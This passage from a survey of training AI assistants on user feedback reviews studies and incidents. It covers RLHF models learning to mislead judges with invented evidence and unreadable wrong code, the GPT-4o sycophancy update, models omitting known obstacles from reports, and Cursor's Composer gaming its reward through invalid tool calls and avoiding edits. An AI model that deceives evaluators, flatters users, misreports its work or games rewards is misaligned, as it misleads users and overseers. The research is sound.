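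Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the reading task with one of two reward models, the first trained on human judgements of arguments in the same task and the second on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between judges (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

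The judges were recruited evaluators, not users. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Most of the readers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, could run the programs, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

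| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there isn't due to a change in the mix of questions. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

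The judges took their time, using the full three minutes on reading questions from both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. But the trained model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test the judge wrote.

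As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled judges far less often. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, like the sycophancy probe in the previous section. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

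### A replication that reversed the reading result

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users, so he was not sceptical of the general risk.

During training, the code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens. The critics estimate that in about 87% of cases the remaining text was too short to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

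They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from roughly half to over 70%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original decline.

In reply, Wen and colleagues argued that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also cut long texts in training. The first point describes users well, since someone who asks an assistant to summarise a report often hasn't read it, but the assistant normally has. Because the text was cut for the model too, it couldn't earn approval by answering correctly. The reading result is therefore best taken as evidence about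 questions that the assistant can't answer and the judge can't check, where training rewards a convincing bluff.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study.

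It is also unclear how far the findings apply to users. Williams and colleagues argue that hired judges are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about them, whereas a conversation can reveal a user's weaknesses. But a programmer who asks for code has more than ten minutes to check it and will eventually run it on her own data, which may expose an error that two or three simple tests miss.

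### Stronger models

Both studies used small models available in 2024, and today's assistants are far more capable. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because their own method found harmful replies only by chance. The replication suggests that greater ability could have the opposite effect, because a model that can answer correctly has less reason to bluff, at least where correct answers earn more approval. Greater ability would therefore help most with questions like those in the reading task and least when users want to hear something false.

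*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extended this research from models serving individual users to models competing for audiences, and again reports that misaligned behaviour emerged. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on tests that Google published with its much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, studied conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, including decisions with real stakes. These experiments can show how well a model manipulates people, but not whether training on clicks would make it do so more often.

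## What happened when live assistants were trained on user reactions

Two companies have published accounts of what happened when they trained their assistants on real users' reactions, which simulated users can't show. Meta trained its chatbot to earn more heart reactions and described a live test of the result in July 2025. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

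### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues, who carried out the Meta project, doubt that annotators who follow researchers' guidelines can represent users. They argue that a chatbot for people with very different goals and values should learn from those people directly. They call a heart reaction a practical proxy and don't claim that it measures true satisfaction.

Meta AI users leave a heart by pressing and holding on a response and picking the emoji. They do this on about one response in a thousand. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and linked to whether people keep using the product. To test that link, they compared the reactions new users left on their first day with whether those users were still active one to two weeks later, controlling for several other factors, such as how many prompts each person had sent.

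| Ten-point increase on the first day in the share of | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

If 30% of new users normally stay, an 8% increase in the odds makes that 31.6%. But people who already like the chatbot will probably leave more hearts and also come back, so earning more hearts wouldn't necessarily keep anyone. The 8% increase also corresponds to a ten-point rise in the share of hearts, which is very large for such a rare reaction. If the share means hearts per message, ten points is a hundred times the usual rate. The strongest training that Meta tested raised the rate by 0.028 points, which on the same scale would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

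Training directly on retention would avoid the need for a proxy, but Han and colleagues found that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single response.

### Predicting hearts

The training set had a million conversations, of which 100,000 had a heart. Users give hearts so rarely that collecting that many takes about 100 million responses. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, took as input the latest prompt and response and up to ten earlier turns. It learned to predict whether the response would get a heart, with responses that got none labelled as negative. On later conversations that it hadn't seen, it scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

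Han and colleagues also tested whether labels from unrelated conversations can train a model to rank two answers to the same question. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. As in the main tests of KTO, though, the labels came from annotators' comparisons, not users' clicks.

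The more practical test used ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. The reward model scored each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in how often users gave hearts when the versions were released. Ten versions are a small sample, but even the lower end of a rough 95% interval is about 0.80. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, together with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to stop releases that users would like less. They warn that using the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

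A high correlation shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that it predicts good answers. The correlation was also measured on models that nobody had optimised for hearts. A model trained to get hearts might get them in ways the earlier versions did not.

### The live test

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on annotators' judgements. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, subject to a KL penalty. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

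| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and with a million prompts per version it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version, and some people leave far more hearts than others, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

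Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the version with a heart-training weight of 0.1 and by 16% in the most strongly trained version. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. If the scores are on the usual scale, the gap of 0.25 between the most strongly trained version and the one without heart training implies that annotators would prefer the latter's answer in about 56% of comparisons. Against the version with a weight of 0.1, they would prefer it in about 52%.

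Han and colleagues found that responses predicted to get more hearts also tended to be more helpful, yet helpfulness still fell as the weight on hearts rose. Their explanation is that training has a limited optimisation budget, so the more it concentrates on hearts, the less it can improve anything else. They considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance.

The lower helpfulness scores from annotators don't prove that the answers got worse for users. The project started from the view that annotators don't represent users, and someone who holds that view could accept lower scores if the answers pleased users more. The extra farewells are harder to defend this way.

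### How the model learned to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. Usually the user had already decided to leave, and that decision led to both the farewell and the heart. The reward model learned only that farewells and hearts go together, so it scored farewells highly. The chatbot could then raise its reward by saying goodbye to users who didn't intend to leave.

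When one user greeted the assistant, the version without heart training asked whether it could help, while a heart-trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most strongly trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Such repetition was most common when a prompt contained no clear request. Both heart-trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the version without heart training. When a user was having a bad day, the original model ended its response by asking what was on the user's mind, while a response with a higher heart score ended with a list of resources.

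The share of messages with "bye" nearly quadrupled, although such messages had been only twice as likely to get a heart. The covariance theorem predicts this kind of amplification for a habit that correlates with high reward. Picking the best of four responses can amplify a habit quickly. If a response with a farewell were picked whenever at least one of the four contained one, a single round of selection would raise the share from 0.72% to 2.8%. Meta's training repeated the selection over thousands of steps, so the other rewards and the KL penalty probably limited the increase.

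But farewells can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, the additional farewells would have raised the number of hearts per message by about 2%, out of the total increase of 28%. Shorter conversations may have contributed more. One heart at the end of a conversation gives a rate of 10% if the conversation has ten messages and 12.5% if the assistant ends it after eight, even though the user is no happier.

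Much of the rest probably came from tone. Han and colleagues found that the responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone may be a real improvement in those conversations, and this is the best argument for counting the experiment as a success. But a cheerful tone doesn't help someone asking about leftover rice if the answer is wrong.

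The heart reward was a poor measure of factual accuracy, so it was unlikely to detect such an answer. Han and colleagues noticed that people often gave hearts to factual answers they *perceived* as correct. The separate safety reward seems to have offset most of the heart reward's bias against valid refusals, since unsafe responses rose by less than one and a half points. But none of the measures that Han and colleagues list for the three versions covers factual accuracy, so cheerful falsehoods could have become more common without affecting any of them except, perhaps, the helpfulness score.

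### The GPT-4o update

At OpenAI, a model with the unwanted habit got through testing and reached the public. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

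In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

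A hypothetical calculation shows how two changes that each look harmless can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction about the rice 0.10 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.12 higher. The developer gives the thumbs reward 20% of the total weight. A separate change cuts the correction's lead in the primary reward to 0.02.

| Changes in the update | Advantage of agreement in the total reward |
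|---|---|
| None | −0.100 |
| Thumbs added | −0.056 |
| Primary reward weakened | −0.020 |
| Both | +0.008 |

A correction still scores higher than agreement when only one of the changes is made. When both are made, agreement scores higher, and further training makes it more common. A developer who tests the changes one at a time, as OpenAI often does before combining them, would miss this effect.

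Commentators have often given a simpler explanation. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, for example, attributes the sycophancy directly to training on the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's account doesn't rule that out. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It may also prefer to blame several causes rather than one. But in its first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so such feedback wasn't new in April, even if the extra reward signal was. Meta can attribute the farewells to hearts because its three versions differed only in the weight on that reward. For GPT-4o, the evidence suggests that thumbs feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy, but not how much.

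### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance.

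Before each release, experienced staff also talk with the new model to see whether its behaviour feels right, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI weighed their reactions and its own good test results against the unease of a few testers, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measurements.

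### When the test shares the bias of the reward

In both cases, the live test measured the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded. Meta trained its model to earn heart reactions and then counted them in the test. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and these ratings were among the results it used to judge the update. Such a test can show whether training made the answers more pleasing to users, but not whether it made them better, because any bias in users' reactions affects the reward and the test in the same way.

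In the earlier rice example, approval rose from 65% to 71% as the assistant became more sycophantic. An A/B test would need only about 1,000 ratings per version to detect that rise, and a larger test would just make the case for release look stronger.

Besides clicks on single responses, OpenAI's test included side-by-side choices and usage. These may well be biased towards sycophancy too, since voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured agreement, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic assistant. Retention, which Meta used to justify its choice of hearts, could therefore have the same bias.

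At both companies, people who read the responses noticed the first signs of trouble. Meta's researchers saw the needless farewells in sample conversations. Sycophancy is harder to measure than farewells, which can easily be counted, and OpenAI's testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the numbers were favourable.

Meta also had the annotators' helpfulness score, which fell as the weight on hearts rose. Its errors are at least partly different from those of hearts. OpenAI had many tests that didn't depend on thumbs, but the results looked good because the tests measured other things. An independent test helps only if it covers the fault, so somebody has to think of the fault beforehand or notice it while reading the assistant's answers.

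Users helped expose the problem after the release. OpenAI was monitoring their feedback that weekend, and in its first statement it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Users can identify flattery as the problem in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs down.

### What OpenAI changed and what it measures now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would rely more on testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy before a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training.

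According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained its next major model to be less sycophantic by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

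This is a large improvement, and scoring flattery directly is a better target than asking people whether they enjoyed a response. But the system card doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results. If it did, the test would miss any flattery the grader fails to recognise, just as a count of thumbs misses flattery that users like. The live figures at least come from a random sample of real responses, not from conversations someone chose for a test.

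OpenAI also kept learning from users. GPT-5 has a router that chooses which model answers each request. OpenAI continuously trains this router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

Later tests cover more of the harm that the April update caused. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that, by its own measure, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for their behaviour, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

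OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, but it does report tests of related faults. In one, simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm and react to the model's replies, which can reveal problems that appear only after many turns. In another, the model's search tool is unavailable, like the broken booking tool in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. At the highest reasoning effort, the rate of failing to disclose this was ten times as high for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra.

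OpenAI also tests the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and checks whether it repeats that error or makes any other. Users' reactions only determine which questions are in the test, not whether the new answers are good, so a pleasing but false answer should fail. But people flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes that reheating made her rice safe won't report the answer, so her conversation won't be in the test.

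OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the tests of user-flagged errors and simulated mental health conversations, and adds the MentalHealthBench benchmark. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a wider programme of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployments, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

There is little outside evidence on whether ChatGPT still flatters people. Some users consider it as sycophantic as ever, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person are too few to settle the question for a product with so many users.

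For the newest models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". According to the company's summary, relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who clicks thumbs up on such a report has no way of knowing what it left out.

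## What can be added to the click or put in its place

CleanRM, the agreement penalty and filtering by a model judge are all meant to improve training on the same clicks. A developer can also collect what the user writes next, what she thinks of the answer after she learns the outcome, or what she does with it. Or the developer can use the clicks only to find answers that an expert should check.

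### What users write next

A user who knows that reheating doesn't make old rice safe can click thumbs down or type "reheating doesn't destroy the toxin". Users write such messages far more often than they click. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in the WildChat collection. About 27% repeated an earlier request and gave feedback on the answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used stricter criteria and found feedback in 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations. Complaints outnumbered signs of satisfaction by more than three to one, so satisfied users are mostly silent here too.

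Shi and colleagues turned each complaint into a comparison, with the answer that drew the complaint as the worse response. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as a shorter answer, and used that summary to write the better response. Training on about 20,000 such pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. But a similar number of GPT-4 comparisons without user feedback raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the complaints. With Qwen 2, the comparisons without user feedback did slightly better (40.6% to 39.4%), but those based on complaints did better when Qwen 2 wrote both responses itself (42.6% to 38.3%).

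Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own answers after reading the complaints, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. A judge model then compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones from the point of view of individual users. The Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. Training on rewrites made without the complaints raised this to only 46.3%, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. The method also needed a separate reward model to discard bad rewrites and poor prompts. Without this filtering, the gain was only 2.5 points.

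In another experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong but didn't correct it. Training on the solutions rewritten after this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This fits the earlier calculation that learning becomes much easier when feedback identifies the faulty step. But human annotators had located the errors beforehand, so the simulated users had information that most real users lack.

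### Learning from a message without a rewrite

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message to grade each token of the original answer, by the self-distillation method described earlier. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the answer and $u$ the user's next message. The advantage of the token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,u,\,y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})},$$

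where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the user's correction lowers the probability of a word in the claim about reheating from 50% to 5%. Its advantage is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes it less likely. Words in the correct advice to throw the rice away keep about the same probability, so their advantage is close to zero. A thumbs down would have counted against both.

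In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and informal words like "Hey" get strongly negative advantages. If the user asks what 27 times 4 is, all the advantages stay near zero. A change of subject therefore does little harm, but a developer who treated every further message as a complaint would penalise a good answer.

The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 conversations, either the ones that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback or a random sample from WildChat. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

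| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and programming (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the method required no annotators, reward model or rewritten answers. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on general requests and lost 1.2 on mathematics and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the method works best when a model already understands feedback well.

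A message can also contain too much, including wishes that apply only to one user or one task. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts before training. Suppose a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. The correction changes how the model answers by default. The analogy request trains a separate add-on that decides when such a refinement is appropriate, and the model learns nothing from the poem request.

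### Do these messages also favour pleasing answers?

Follow-up messages are also likely to favour answers that please. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model towards what the writer of each message values. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats follow-up messages as attempts to get a more satisfying answer. If a user wants the rice to be safe, her messages will push the model towards telling her that it is.

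Written objections have one advantage over clicks, which is that they can include reasons. In the earlier example, one user in five can check the answer. Of 1,000 users who get the right answer, 400 disapprove, and none of them can check it. Of 1,000 users who get the wrong answer, only 280 disapprove, but 200 of those know why it is wrong. Clicks would teach a model the wrong answer because fewer users disapprove of it. If the same users wrote their objections, only those 200 could give a sound reason, so a model that weighed reasons could learn the right answer.

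Current models don't weigh reasons reliably. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that models give way more readily to an objection in a follow-up message than to the same objection shown alongside the original answer. Casual feedback also swayed models more than formal criticism, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges without any content made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, found that such challenges can prompt a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering. The token-grading method doesn't allow this reasoning because it rescores the old answer directly. If a model changes its answer when asked "are you sure?", this training could make it give the changed answer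 from the start.

Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the samples they read, users praised the model for fulfilling requests it should have refused. But the reward model in *WildReward*, which learned from follow-up messages, did especially well on tests of correctness. The paper attributes this to users complaining about long answers that are wrong. Such complaints, like the errors that ChatGPT's users flag, leave out mistakes that nobody notices.

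The main tests in the three training studies don't measure sycophancy, so they can't settle the question. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. The method also works fast. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. That speed helps the model match a user's taste in style, but it would also help someone steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt in which the model reads the feedback, so that the model doesn't follow every wish.

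### Asking again after the outcome

A more direct way to deal with pleasing but bad advice is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcome of the advice and show it to the judge before the rating. Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{conversation})\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s).$$

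Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs. $U(s)$ is how well her decision turns out in that state, $b$ is what she believes after the conversation, and $P$ is the probability that the simulator assigns. An assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making her too optimistic. Nothing it says can change $P$, so it can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by helping her make a better decision.

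Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that had access to the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. They scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature she required. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met her needs. After training on immediate feedback, a Llama 2 model got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit was −0.71. In one conversation, a model trained this way falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution. When training used simulated outcomes, the rating was 0.41, but the true benefit rose to 0.18.

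They then recruited 200 people to shop with a Llama 3 model trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant straight after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
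| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that relied on the first rating would have found no real difference between the two assistants. Training with simulated outcomes also made the model slightly less sycophantic on a separate test, lowering its score from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better). Training with immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700.

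The shop is an easy case, however, because a list of features is enough to show whether the purchase was a mistake. To simulate what happens after someone eats reheated rice, the simulator has to account for the fact that the rice can make people ill. If it wrongly treats the rice as harmless, as the assistant does, the simulated user stays well and approves of the assistant's answer.

Even real outcomes can mislead if harm is rare. Suppose one in ten people who follow the bad advice gets ill. The other nine will probably still approve the next day, so the wrong answer could have an approval rate of 90%. People who threw their rice away never find out whether it would have harmed them. A yes-or-no rating also gives food poisoning the same weight as a saved dinner. For rare but serious harms, the judge therefore needs to see the overall risk instead of one person's outcome.

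Real outcomes also take time to observe. Liang and colleagues prove that, if each day's consequences count $\gamma$ times as much as the previous day's, waiting $N$ days misses at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two policies. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that bound is 43% after a week and 4% after a month. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and many users won't answer a question about a month-old conversation, which could make selection bias worse than with immediate clicks. Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait, but the developer has to trust the simulator.

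### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

Some products get a yes or no from an action the user would take anyway. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. She presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

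$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so the feedback nearly always concerns the current model. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The main improvement was that Tab showed programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

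This feedback avoids several weaknesses of thumbs. A suggestion is short, so a rejection covers much less text than a thumbs down on a 500-word answer. Ignoring a suggestion also counts as feedback. In an open imitation of Cursor's system, RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A distracted programmer may produce a false rejection, but the data don't come only from people who chose to give feedback. A programmer who accepts bad code also has to deal with the problems it causes, so she has a reason to check it carefully.

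Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without serving the reward's purpose. One involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. This is a new kind of selection bias, because the model's own behaviour determined which failures were missing from the data. Cursor fixed it by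 counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in a live product, because users who want to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is convincing for failures that get in the user's way, but code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for months and still count as a success. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted many wrong programs even though they could run them.

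Longer tasks will also slow the feedback. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for several hours at a time. Users will then give feedback less often, but it will be more informative because they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Yes-or-no feedback works best when the output is short and the user can inspect all of it and has to respond to it anyway. Few answers in a chat meet these conditions. A developer could record whether a user copies an answer, but people will also copy a reassuring falsehood and send it to a friend.

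### Using clicks only to find faults

The most cautious remedy is to keep clicks out of the reward. A thumbs down sends the conversation to an expert, who decides whether the answer was wrong and, if so, how to correct it. The developer then trains or tests the model on the expert's judgement. If the user hit the wrong icon, the expert loses a few minutes, but the mistake doesn't change the model.

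On ordinary questions, clicks can save experts a lot of work. In the earlier example, an expert who reads only the answers with a thumbs down finds a fault in 64% of them, compared with 10% in a random sample. But on questions with an unwelcome answer, only 7% of the answers with a thumbs down are wrong, compared with 12% of those with a thumbs up. Experts therefore need to read a random sample as well, especially on subjects where people hope for a particular answer.

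This remedy has the least direct evidence, although OpenAI's tests on user-flagged errors follow the same principle. The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the experts should be people. On complaints from real conversations, their model judge preferred the revision that had fixed the problem in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. However, the labels behind these figures are unreliable. Clicks can also help with conversations that nobody rated. Shi and colleagues found complaints using criteria that an earlier project had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. GPT-4 applied these criteria about as consistently as human annotators did.

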